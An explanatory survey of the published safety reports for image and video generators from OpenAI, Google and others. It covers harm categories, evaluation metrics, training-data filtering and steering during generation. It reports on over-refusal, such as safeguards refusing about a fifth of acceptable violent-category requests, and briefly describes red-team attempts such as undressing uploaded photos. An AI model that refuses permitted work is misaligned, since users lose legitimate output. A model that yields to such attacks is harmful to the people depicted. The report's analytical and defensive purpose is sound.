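# Safety policies and harm evaluations in the technical reports of image and video generators

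## What are safety reports for image and video generators?

An image or video generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture or a clip. Companies that release one often publish a document describing what the generator must not produce, the safeguards around it, and how those safeguards performed in tests. OpenAI calls most of its documents "system cards". Google and Google DeepMind publish "model cards" and occasionally a longer "technical report". The developer writes the document, runs or commissions most of the tests, and chooses which figures to include, which is a reason to read these reports carefully. They are still often the best source available, because few people outside the companies ever see how the safeguards fit together.

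### How a generator works

Most generators of the past few years use latent diffusion. To train one, the developer first uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and restore it, to turn each training image or video into a much smaller array of numbers, called its latent. *Veo*, Google's report on the video generator Veo 3, explains that a network learns faster from latents than from raw pixels or sound waves. The developer then mixes random noise into the latent and trains a second network, the denoiser, to remove it. In the standard formulation, the mixture is √a · x + √(1 − a) · n, where x is the clean latent, n is the noise, and a runs from nearly 1 (almost clean) down to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The denoiser receives the mixture, the noise level and usually a caption, and is trained to reduce the gap between its estimate of the noise and the noise that was added.

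To generate an image or video, the program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, with the prompt in place of the caption, until a clean latent remains. The autoencoder then expands that latent into pixels. The program does not look up stored pictures during this process, so deleting a file after training does not remove what the network learned from it.

Video adds a time dimension. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes the company's first public video generator, which splits compressed video into "spacetime patches", small blocks that each cover part of the frame for a short time. Sora works on many frames at once, which keeps a person looking the same after leaving the frame and returning. Veo 3 removes noise from sound and picture together. Both models can also animate a still image (image-to-video).

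Since 2025, some generators have been built into language models. OpenAI announced in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) that image generation was now part of GPT-4o, the model that answered ChatGPT users in text. According to The Verge, that generator is autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture in sequence, left to right and top to bottom, much as a language model writes a sentence, while OpenAI's older DALL·E models made the whole image at once. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) introduced a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason about a request before making an image. Google's counterpart for video is Gemini Omni Flash, a single transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that takes in text, images, audio and video. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), gives little more detail about the architecture.

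Building an image generator into a language model changes where a developer can intervene for safety. With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT wrote the prompt for a separate image model and could remove a public figure's name from it. The AI newsletter Interconnects argued that building the generator into the language model gives a developer more control, because the training that shapes the model's other behaviour can also shape its images. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the newest of OpenAI's image cards considered here, OpenAI still has a language model check each request before the image generator receives it.

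### Where a safeguard can act

Developers can first apply safeguards to the training data. The Imagen 3 Team at Google, in *Imagen 3* (2024), removed unsafe, violent and low-quality images before training its image generator. A developer can also train the model to answer a bad request with a harmless picture, as OpenAI did for the thinking mode of Images 2.0. Once the generator is in use, a safeguard can check the prompt and any photograph or video the user uploads, and stop the request. This is called input blocking. Output blocking means checking the finished image or clip and withholding it if necessary. Often a single monitor, a separate model that judges content against the developer's policy, does both.

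Developers apply the last safeguards at distribution. They attach provenance signals, which are metadata or hidden watermarks that show a file was made with AI. They also filter public feeds, accept user reports and suspend accounts.

How many of these points a developer controls depends on how it releases the model. A company that runs the generator on its own servers can control all of them. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the checks on prompts, uploads and outputs are separate software that a user can leave out. The effects of the developer's work on the data and the model remain in the downloaded copy, but anyone who has the file can alter them with further training.

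### System cards, model cards and technical reports

In principle, model cards, technical reports and system cards differ in what they cover. A model card summarises a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) defines it as essential information on a model, "including known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance". Technical reports, which the same page compares to academic papers, describe a model's capabilities, limitations and benchmark scores, and usually how the developer built it. A system card covers the product, which is the model together with its safety stack (the filters and checks around it).

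Each result in these reports describes one combination of model and filters at the time it was tested. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines an AI system as a trained model, possibly with input or output filters, that is ready to go into a product. One model can be part of several systems. Before DALL·E 3 was released, outside testers used it both through ChatGPT and through the API, the interface for programmers. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) warns that the safeguards on the two routes sometimes differed and could lead to different results. The Imagen 3 Team gives a similar caution about its quality scores, because products that use the model may not perform like the configuration it tested.

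These types of document overlap in practice. OpenAI says that both model cards and system cards inspired its DALL·E 3 document. Google's Veo report has the format of a technical report, but most of its few pages are about safety. The Gemini Omni Flash card lists the kinds of safety test that Google ran but gives no results. Google staff also write internal cards that record performance and safety metrics before a release, and the public cards contain a selection of this information.

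Model cards also change after publication. Google DeepMind first published the Gemini Omni Flash card on 19 May 2026, and its index, *Model cards*, lists an update on 27 August. Citations of a card should therefore include the version date.

### Four measures

Most safety figures in these reports are versions of four quantities, which can be defined with an invented example. Suppose a tester sends a generator 100 requests. Twenty ask for forbidden images that the generator would produce without safeguards, and the other 80 are harmless. The safeguards block 24 of the 100 requests.

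| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Allowed requests | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

- **Recall** is the share of truly violating items that the safeguards catch: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- **Precision** is the share of blocked items that really did violate the policy: 18 of 24, or 75%.
- **Violation rate** is the share of all tested requests that end in forbidden content: 2 of 100, or 2%.
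- **Over-refusal** is the blocking of things that the policy allows: 6 of 80, or 7.5%.

None of these metrics is enough on its own. A generator that blocked all 100 requests would have perfect recall and a violation rate of zero, but it would be useless. Google concedes in the Veo report that refusing every request would technically comply with its content policy but fail users.

The mix of requests matters just as much. If the safeguards stay the same but only 2 requests in 100 are forbidden, which is closer to ordinary use, recall stays at 90% and over-refusal at 7.5%, while the violation rate drops to 0.2%. Precision drops to about 20%, because wrongly blocked harmless requests now far outnumber rightly blocked ones. OpenAI tests its image generators with adversarial prompts, which are written to produce forbidden pictures, and notes in the Images 2.0 and 2.5 cards that the results do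 not represent normal traffic.

Developers do not always use these names. In the Sora card, "accuracy" for nudity is the share of violating samples that the filters stopped, which is recall. The Images 2.0 card has a "combined total detection rate", which OpenAI equates with recall, and a "safe output" share, which is 100% minus the violation rate if one counts images instead of requests. Precision also depends on the policy. OpenAI's policy for Sora allowed non-sexual drawings of children but not realistic images of them, so when the company tested its filter for under-18s, each cartoon child the filter flagged counted as an error.

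All four quantities describe the generator's output, but harm also depends on what happens to that output afterward. Weidinger and colleagues call this kind of test "capability evaluation" and argue that a full assessment needs two further layers, one on how people use and respond to a system and one on its effects on society. For instance, whether a fake news photograph deceives anyone depends on who sees it and whether it is labeled. They also found in 2023 that developers' evaluations differed too much to compare easily.

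### From DALL·E 2 to the 2026 cards

The series starts in April 2022 with DALL·E 2, which OpenAI did not open to the public at first. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported in mid-May that early users had made more than 3 million images and that the company would soon admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. The system card accompanied this preview and included a section on risks and limitations. A 2022 article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, quotes the card's concern that even a harmless preview might spur others to invest in the same technology.

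By October 2023, OpenAI was adding DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT, a mass-market product, and the model's system card deals more with engineering. It lists the filters, describes how OpenAI built a classifier for sexualised images, and reports on more than 100,000 requests from an early trial. Google's Imagen 3 report followed in 2024. It first covers picture quality, with 366,569 ratings from 3,225 people, and then responsible development.

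The Sora card of December 2024 extended these reports to video. External testers in nine countries had tried more than 15,000 generations over the preceding months. In March 2025, OpenAI covered GPT-4o's built-in image generator in an addendum to the language model's existing card. The addendum concentrated on the risks that the new ability added. Google published cards for its image generator Imagen 4 and its video generator Veo 3 in 2025, along with the separate Veo report. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* came out that September and covered a model that could also generate matching sound. In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) placed Google's most advanced image generator within its main Gemini family.

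OpenAI's 2026 cards are more explicit about measurement. The Images 2.0 card, from April, defines each quantity it reports and gives the counts behind the percentages. The Images 2.5 card, dated 8 September, breaks the results down by type of content and marks which differences from the previous generator are statistically significant. Google has mostly published short cards. One of them, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* from February, compares the model's picture-quality scores with those of named rivals. The Images 2.5 card compares safety results only with those of OpenAI's own earlier product, so readers can't use them to rank companies.

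### What is on offer in December 2026

OpenAI has not offered Sora since 26 April 2026, according to a notice now on the original launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Constantin's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) attributes the closure to the computing power Sora used. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* (October 2026) suggests that the closure may not be final. Some of the most detailed public evidence on video safeguards therefore concerns a product that is currently unavailable. OpenAI's current generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5, makes still images.

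Google's current range includes Nano Banana 2.1 for images and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and Veo 3.1 Lite for video. All three have model cards. Google last updated the Nano Banana card in October 2026, the Omni card in November 2026 and the Veo card in April 2026. Google had marked Imagen 4 as deprecated in its list for developers by July, but the Imagen 4 card is still in the index.

Many other generators compete with these. Collier's *Best AI Art Generators in 2026* (2026), a comparison from late November, includes Adobe Firefly and Midjourney. Meta launched a new image generator in the summer, which Schwartz tested in *I made Meta AI, ChatGPT, and Nano Banana 2 compete* (2026). Chinese companies are especially strong in video. In mid-November, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings on Arena, where users vote blind between models, listed ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 sixth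 and seventh for video and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 eighth. Two weeks later, IT之家 reported that ByteDance's image generator Seedream 5.5 had entered the image ranking at number 11. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a hands-on comparison of video models, adds Kling 4.0, from the video company Kuaishou, and Vidu Q4 Preview, from the start-up Shengshu.

OpenAI and Google have the longest public series of cards with a safety section, and most of the detailed evidence comes from them. Alibaba and ByteDance published technical reports on earlier Wan, Seedream and Seedance models in 2025, but these mainly cover architecture and picture quality. A high popularity ranking does not indicate how much a developer has disclosed.

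### Why developers publish

OpenAI published the DALL·E 2 card before it had made any commitment to publish safety reports. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to publish a report with every significant new model, covering safety evaluations, important limitations, risks such as bias, and adversarial testing results. The commitment applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, and DALL·E 2 was the stated threshold for image models. Adobe and Stability AI, the developer of the open-weight Stable Diffusion, joined that September. Midjourney, ByteDance, Alibaba and Kuaishou did not sign, and the commitments set no penalty for breaking them. There is also a commercial motive for publishing, as Google includes model cards in its documentation for business customers.

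Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025. As a rule of thumb, European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a text-to-image or text-to-video model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The provider must prepare technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, give information to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Only the summary is public, and it covers training data rather than safety tests. Providers of most open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties.

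The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents to the authorities. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI and Google signed and Meta declined to sign, commits them to writing a safety report for each model. They send the report to the AI Office and publish a summary only if that would help assess or reduce the systemic risk. A separate article of the Act requires providers to mark AI-made images and video in machine-readable form, but does not require them to report on the generator.

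California comes closer to requiring a card. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report for each new model they deploy, which can be part of a system card or model card. The largest developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines by events such as an attack that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also applies to the most powerful models. Another California law, AB 2013, covers generative AI more widely but requires only a description of the training data.

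It is unclear whether SB 53 covers image generators. A stand-alone diffusion model may well fall below the law's threshold, while one inside a large language model may not. If the law does apply, the pages on biological and cyber risk in the Images 2.5 card come closest to what it requires. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act, as adopted, requires OpenAI to publish the violation rates for sexual content, violence and hate that fill most of the card's tables.

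## What do developers count as harmful content?

No law prescribes which categories of content to forbid, so each developer writes its own list. The table compares three documents from OpenAI with three from Google. "Yes" means the document bans the content or names it as a target of content-safety tests.

| | Sora | Sora 2 | Images 2.5 | Imagen 3 | Veo 3 | Gemini 3 Pro Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
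| Sexual exploitation of children | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harassment or abuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Violence and gore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Self-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Promoting suicide |
| Crime or dangerous instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
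| Political or deceptive content | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Misuse of a real person's likeness | Yes | Yes | Under "Other" | – | Deepfakes | – |
| Extremism | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Intellectual property | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Religious figures and satire | – | – | Under "Other" | – | – | – |
| Medical advice against consensus | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

All six documents list the first four categories, and only the Gemini card leaves out violence and gore. Coverage of the categories further down the table differs between companies and between documents from the same company.

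A developer may still prohibit content marked with a dash. Google introduces its lists with "such as" or "including", and both companies have general usage policies that apply to all their products. For example, *Imagen 3* discusses disinformation and fraud as risks, but its policy list includes neither. Google also tested whether Imagen 3 and Veo 3 could help with hacking, separately from the content policy.

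OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the successor to Images 2.5 on 4 November. The new model can also make GIFs, so OpenAI's image policy now has to cover moving images too. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of system cards, includes a separate card for Images 2.6.

### Labels without definitions

Two developers can restrict the same category of content but set different limits. Google's policy lists ban "sexually explicit" content, while the first Sora system card uses a broader heading, "Nudity & Suggestive Content". A swimwear advertisement with a provocative pose could break a rule against suggestive content without breaking one against explicit content.

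Many labels have no definition. In the Images 2.5 results, OpenAI explains only the category "Other", in a footnote. It includes religious figures, religious satire, and fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, as well as "jailbreak attempts" (tricks to get around a model's rules) and "image-based requests". The last two describe how a user asks for something rather than what the picture shows, so it is hard to know what kind of harm "Other" measures.

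OpenAI's label for political content has become vaguer over time. In 2024 the company said its Sora classifiers targeted deceptive election content depicting fraudulent, unethical or illegal activity. The Sora 2 card uses the label "violative political persuasion", which implies that some political persuasion is acceptable but gives no way to tell which. The Images 2.5 card uses just "Political".

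The Sora 2 card also contains several lists that do not match. OpenAI prohibits impersonation, scams and fraud, but the results table has no row for any of them, or for the "wrongdoing" that external testers looked for. The table does have a row for self-harm, which is missing from the prohibitions in the card's summary of OpenAI's usage policies, so readers can't assume that the table tests the published rules.

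The filters that customers encounter use yet another set of names. Google Cloud's documentation for businesses that use Veo lists the codes that appear when a filter rejects a request. They include "celebrity", "third-party content", "toxic" and "vulgar", none of which is a heading in the Veo report. Most of the descriptions are circular (the one for "toxic" is "Toxic content"), but the celebrity entry specifies photorealistic images of prominent people. It also refers to an allowlist of approved projects, so whether a filter rejects a request can depend on the customer.

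OpenAI's GPT-4o image addendum has the most useful definitions. OpenAI generally allows violence in artistic or fictional settings but tries to prevent photorealistic, graphically violent images "in certain contexts", which the addendum doesn't specify. OpenAI also allows hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral settings if the image doesn't clearly praise an extremist agenda.

### Misuse and innocent failure

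Google's Imagen 3 and Veo reports also distinguish harmful content that results from "intentional adversarial misuse" from harmful content that results from unintentional failure during harmless use. Misuse includes making disinformation, fraudulent material or hate content, and the Veo report adds NCII (sexual or nude pictures of a real person made or shared without consent) and child sexual abuse material.

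The other group is harmful content that a generator produces in response to a harmless request. Google gives the example of someone who asks Veo for "a video of a civil conflict". A generator could fulfil that request without gore, for instance by showing soldiers on a street corner. If it produces extreme gore instead, Google counts that as a failure of the model. This group also includes stereotypes. The Imagen 3 report says that some image generators have oversexualised women and girls, and the Veo report warns that video could exaggerate movements and gestures in ways that reinforce bias.

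The two problems need different safeguards and different tests. A prompt filter can block an open request for gore, but there is no good reason to block the civil-conflict request. For that request, the developer has to change the model or check the finished video. Testing with adversarial prompts shows how the system handles people trying to break it, but reveals little about how often ordinary requests produce harmful content.

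OpenAI has tested for the second problem, though it does not use Google's two headings. For Sora, it used GPT-4 to write extra test prompts for "unintended racy content" because naturally occurring examples were scarce. *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content*, a report by the campaign group Ekō, describes failures of this type in the next version. Ekō found that basic prompts could produce violent videos, and that some videos showed Black boys as armed or aggressive when the prompt had not mentioned race.

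A developer cannot always tell an innocent user from a malicious one. Someone hoping for gore might also type "a video of a civil conflict" because it sounds harmless. OpenAI says the monitor for Images 2.5 is trained to reason about "prompt intent" as well as content policies. Its description of the monitor for Images 2.0 is otherwise similar but does not mention prompt intent. The newer monitor still has to infer intent from the request and any uploaded pictures.

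### What a list written for text leaves out

Some of these categories come from policies for language models. The Gemini 3 Pro Image card reproduces the safety policy for Gemini as a whole, and most of the policy's examples are things a person could say or write, such as dehumanising a protected group, promoting suicide, giving dangerous instructions and encouraging violence. The last item is medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. The list for Imagen 3, a stand-alone image generator, doesn't include medical advice, but it does include violence and gore.

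The medical rule makes sense for this model. Google DeepMind recommends Gemini 3 Pro Image for infographics and for posters with clear text, and a professional-looking poster for a fake cancer cure could do as much damage as the same advice from a chatbot. The card's omission of violence and gore is harder to explain. Its example of harassment is encouraging violence against people, but a realistic picture of a mutilated body does not need to encourage anything. Google may well block such pictures under another policy, and it refers readers to the main Gemini 3 Pro card for more detail, but they could not tell from the image card alone.

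Realism is another thing text policies tend to miss. OpenAI's rule on violence in the GPT-4o addendum depends partly on whether the picture looks like a photograph, and written descriptions have no real equivalent. Harm can also come from how a picture shows its subject. Google tests for "over-sexualization" separately from explicit content, since pose, clothing and camera angle can sexualise someone without nudity.

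A prompt and an output that are each harmless alone can also be harmful together. The Imagen 3 and Veo reports both give the example of the prompt "image of a pig". If the output shows a person from a marginalised group, the combination is degrading, but a filter that checked only the prompt or only the output would miss it. Google therefore uses a classifier that checks both together.

A text-based list of harms is even less adequate for content with sound and movement. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, OpenAI set stricter policies for video than for still images because of the added realism, motion and audio. The Sora 2 card does not list the differences for each rule.

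### Harm that depends on context

Some images and videos become harmful only when someone makes a false claim about them. OpenAI's Sora card gives the example of a protest scene, which a film-maker might want for a drama but which becomes disinformation if someone posts it as footage of a real event. The prompt and the video can be identical in both cases, so a filter that checks only those cannot tell the two uses apart. OpenAI concludes that preventing every form of "contextually problematic content" is neither practical nor advisable.

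Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's Sora is Here*, published around the time of the launch, explains why this kind of deception is hard to undo. People judge footage partly by what they know about its genre, maker and origin, and that information is difficult to restore once lost. The article also judged Sora too poor at human movement to produce very believable protest footage. By September 2025, OpenAI was describing Sora 2's output as "hyperrealistic", so viewers could not rely on that weakness for long.

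Harassment can depend on context too. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-4o addendum that a user might bully someone with an image whose meaning only the victim would recognise. Hypothetically, a picture of an ordinary front door could be a threat if it resembles the recipient's own, but published lists of forbidden content are unlikely to cover such an image.

Developers' release tests miss harm that depends on how people later use an output, because an acceptable protest scene counts as safe even if someone later uses it to deceive people. For this kind of harm, developers rely mostly on safeguards that act after generation, such as user reports, human review and provenance signals.

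A company that runs the platform where people watch its videos can also be stricter about distribution than about creation. OpenAI's *Sora feed philosophy* has a separate list of content that the company might remove from Sora's public feed, including graphic violence, extremist propaganda and content that promotes or depicts self-harm. The GPT-4o addendum's rule on making self-harm images is narrower, covering only images that promote or facilitate self-harm. OpenAI had no such control over clips that people downloaded from Sora and posted elsewhere.

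### How the lines have moved

OpenAI has changed its policy on images of public figures more than once. In the DALL·E series, it used technical measures intended to prevent any image of a public figure. In the first Sora product, a language model rewrote prompts and removed public figures' names. In March 2025, the GPT-4o addendum allowed images of adult public figures, subject to the same restrictions as edits to photographs of real people. OpenAI still tried to block erotic, hateful and certain other harmful images of them, as well as photorealistic images of public figures who were minors. Public figures could also opt out of being depicted.

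In *Introducing 4o image generation*, the programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's new image policy "much more permissive" than the one for DALL·E. OpenAI was stricter with video six months later, when it launched Sora 2 without text-to-video generation of public figures and allowed depictions of real people only if they had consented through a feature of the app.

In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, described the 2025 changes as a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm. OpenAI created the opt-out list partly because it did not want to decide who was important enough to deserve protection. Jang also noted that the model had previously refused to make a person in a photograph heavier or make their eyes look more Asian. Refusing these edits implied that there was something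 offensive about those features.

OpenAI also became more permissive about hate symbols. It filtered some of them out of the first Sora's training data, while the GPT-4o addendum allows them in the settings described above. Jang argued that completely banning swastikas, for example, could erase them from genuinely educational work.

The rules on artists became firmer over the same period. Sora rewrote prompts that asked for the style of a living artist, and the GPT-4o generator refused them. But the restriction applied only to individual artists. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images*, users could still imitate animation studios, which is how pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli spread across the internet.

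The Images 2.0 card also reports that OpenAI moved from "a raw taxonomy-matching approach" to judging outputs by their risk of real harm. A swastika in a history poster might have counted as a violation under the older method because it matches the category for hate, whereas the grader should now ask whether the poster is likely to hurt anyone. The new method seems closer to what people care about, but it leaves more to the grader's judgement, and OpenAI has not published the criteria. Figures from before and after the change are also hard to compare.

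### How much should developers forbid?

Jang argues for narrower bans because the harm done by refusing is easy to overlook. People can see and complain about something hurtful that a generator makes, but nothing shows what they lost when it refuses a harmless joke or a history lesson. Jang also thinks that AI companies' employees should not decide what other people may create, and says they are regularly surprised by what users do with a new product.

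Refusing acceptable requests affects artists considerably. Before releasing Sora, OpenAI gave early access to more than 300 users in over 60 countries, who made more than 500,000 requests. It concluded that artists needed more freedom in some sensitive areas than ChatGPT would normally give them. Violence is one example, since war films and horror comics depend on it. In one of OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o generator, the full set of safeguards refused about a fifth of the acceptable requests in the category for violent, abusive and hateful images.

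Bans on depicting real people are a particular problem for satirists, because a caricature fails if nobody recognises its target. In 2025, OpenAI named satire and political speech among the benefits of allowing images of public figures. Yet the Images 2.5 card lists religious satire among the things its system "should be protected against", without explaining whether this includes mild jokes.

People who want wider bans point out that the people depicted may never have agreed to it. The technology site BGR objected to how easily ChatGPT could now create deepfakes of public figures. An opt-out system also requires the person depicted to know that the list exists and ask to join it. Jang weighs everyday benefits to users against possible harms, but with a deepfake the user gets the benefit and someone else suffers the harm. It is reasonable to hold deepfakes to a higher standard than pictures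 that affect only the person who asked for them.

Ekō's findings support stricter limits less directly. Ekō reports that Sora 2 recommended antisemitic caricatures and racist memes to teenagers' accounts within minutes of sign-up. It says this material already broke OpenAI's rules, so the immediate problem was enforcement. Wider bans could still help if they gave an unreliable filter more margin for error, but they would also block more acceptable work.

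*Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the percentage of failures matters less than how bad they are. It suggests that developers can be less strict if the failures are borderline cases, but that strict limits may be necessary if they include identifiable child abuse material or serious help towards a catastrophe. This seems right, but the published categories make it hard to apply. A single "Sexual" row can combine a slightly suggestive portrait with a fake nude of a real person, and the total does not show which got through.

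One possible compromise is to treat art and photorealism differently. *Feature Request*, a post by the user tong-118 on OpenAI's community forum, proposes exempting traditional fine art from the rules on public figures while keeping the existing protections for realistic images. Google Cloud's description of its celebrity filter already refers only to photorealistic pictures. An exception for art would give portrait painters and political cartoonists more freedom, and few people would mistake a charcoal drawing for evidence of a real event. It would do little about hate or harassment, though, since images like the antisemitic caricatures that Ekō found don't need to look real to be harmful.

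## What can be changed in the training data and the model itself?

Developers can filter the training data to try to keep a generator from learning forbidden content. They can also alter the trained model or steer the denoising process during generation.

### How developers filter training data

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) is one of the fullest public accounts of changes to training data. OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images, far too many for people to check, so it also trained classifiers to find graphic violence and sexual content.

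OpenAI first wrote a specification for each category and collected a few hundred positive and negative examples. It then improved the classifiers through active learning, in which people label only the images likely to improve the classifier. To reduce false alarms, OpenAI set the classifier to flag almost anything suspicious and had people label what it flagged, most of which was harmless. To find violating images that the classifier still missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it on different parts of the labelled data, noted which known violating images they tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled collection for similar images.

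Finally, OpenAI ran the classifiers over the whole dataset, with thresholds that favoured recall over precision. It reasoned that a developer can always train a model on more data later, but can't easily remove what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that broke no rule.

Even an accurate filter can discard many harmless images. *DataComp* (2023), which describes a large public collection of captioned web images, reports a classifier for explicit images with 97.4% accuracy on held-out test data. If it made mistakes equally often on explicit and harmless images, and a developer ran it on 100 million images, one million of them explicit, it would miss 26,000 explicit images and discard almost 2.6 million harmless ones.

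Captions need filtering too, because they teach the model which words go with which pictures. *DataComp* scored captions with Detoxify, a model that detects toxic comments, and chose a strict threshold after checking samples by hand, but some explicit captions still got through. For *Imagen 3*, Google removed unsafe captions and personal information. It also removed AI-generated images so that the model would not copy their flaws.

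*MONET* (2026), a more recent example, gives figures for filtering an open dataset drawn mainly from the web. It first dropped 1.29 million images that were missing from a safety-checked version of LAION, a public collection in which others had found child abuse material. It then ran three classifiers for explicit content and removed another 1.19 million images that at least one of them flagged. A final check of the 100 nearest neighbours of a small set of explicit images found nothing more, though this method would reveal little about harmful images that look different from that set. The filtering removed 2.1% of the pool and left 118.6 million images. Many reports give far less detail. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), on a new image generator, gives its safety filter one sentence, which says that a pretrained classifier detects and removes potentially inappropriate images.

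Even less information is available about filtering video data. OpenAI says it filtered all of Sora's training data with an extension of the DALL·E methods, removing the most explicit and violent material. It does not report error rates or how much it removed, and does not explain how it treated long clips with only a few explicit seconds.

### How filtering changed the balance of men and women

To test its filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it, but it also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy already generated more men than women, and the filtered copy generated almost only men.

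OpenAI suspected two reasons why filtering removed a larger share of the images of women. Images of women in the original data may have been sexualised more often, so a filter for sexual content would remove more of them, and the classifiers may themselves have been biased. Word counts in the captions confirmed the imbalance, as filtering had made "woman" 14% less frequent but "man" only 6%.

OpenAI's remedy was to make some of the remaining images count for more in training. It illustrates the idea with a dataset of half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, cats make up two thirds of what is left, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. To do this without listing the affected groups by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and weighted each image by

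w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the pet example, the formula gives 1.5 for dogs and 0.75 for cats, which is the same two-to-one ratio. OpenAI kept this classifier simple because a more powerful one might have learned the filters' exact rule instead of the broad groups they affected.

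After reweighting, the frequency of both words was within 1% of its original value. Reweighting undid only the bias that the filter had added. The original data still led to more images of male chief executives than female ones.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad training-data filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This left more training data and reduced the bias against depicting women, but the model was also trained on more mildly sexual or violent pictures, so OpenAI had to rely more on later safeguards.

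OpenAI's 2022 post also covers the copying of training images. The company generated images for 50,000 training captions and found a few hundred near-exact copies, almost all of them simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the data. Removing duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter. A model trained on the remainder produced no copies in the same test, and people slightly preferred its images.

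### Why a filtered model can still make harmful images

Generators are useful because they can combine things that never appear together in their training data. The sample prompt on the model card for FLUX.2 dev, an open-weight image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs, describes a hermit crab using a soda can as its shell. The model can generate that scene without having been trained on a photograph of it, if it has learned about crabs and cans separately. In the same way, a model can learn what children look like from family photographs and what naked bodies look like from legal pictures of adults, and combine the two.

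Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) gives this as a reason to filter legal pornography and nudity as well as known abuse material. But a developer cannot remove every ingredient, because a generator trained without images of children, skin or beds would be useless for ordinary family scenes. The more a developer filters, the more harmless knowledge the model loses.

Uploaded images create another gap. If someone asks a generator to undress a person in a photograph, the photograph supplies the face, so it doesn't matter whether that person was in the training data. The testers Black Forest Labs hired tried this, along with requests to make people look younger or to merge several people into one forbidden figure. They also wrote prompts that combined individually acceptable features into a forbidden image.

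### Steering the model during generation

In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Patrick Schramowski and colleagues showed how to push a picture away from unsafe content without retraining the model. Diffusion generators normally make two noise estimates at each step, one with the prompt (e_p) and one without it (e_0). They then exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely:

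e = e_0 + s · (e_p − e_0),

where s is the strength of the effect. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third estimate, e_h, for a text that describes unwanted content such as nudity or violence. In simplified form, the calculation becomes

e = e_0 + s · [(e_p − e_0) − m · (e_h − e_0)].

The correction m is zero wherever the prompt isn't pulling the picture towards the unwanted text, so harmless parts should change little.

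Schramowski and colleagues also published I2P, a test set of 4,703 prompts written by real users. Some asked for inappropriate images, while others did not mention such content but could still lead the open-weight generator Stable Diffusion to produce it. I2P became a standard test, but it is now too easy to be very informative. *InGuard* (2026), by Wang, Li and colleagues at Alibaba, tested five current open-weight generators on I2P's sexual prompts, and they produced pornographic images for 3% to 16% of the prompts. The same generators did so for 31% to 77% of the team's own prompts, which were written from descriptions of real images.

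OpenAI used a related method in DALL·E 3 for innocent prompts that produced suggestive images. If a classifier flagged the finished image as too sexual, the system generated it again, using the classifier to steer the denoising away from similar results. On an adversarial set of prompts, the share of unintended suggestive images fell to 0.7%.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

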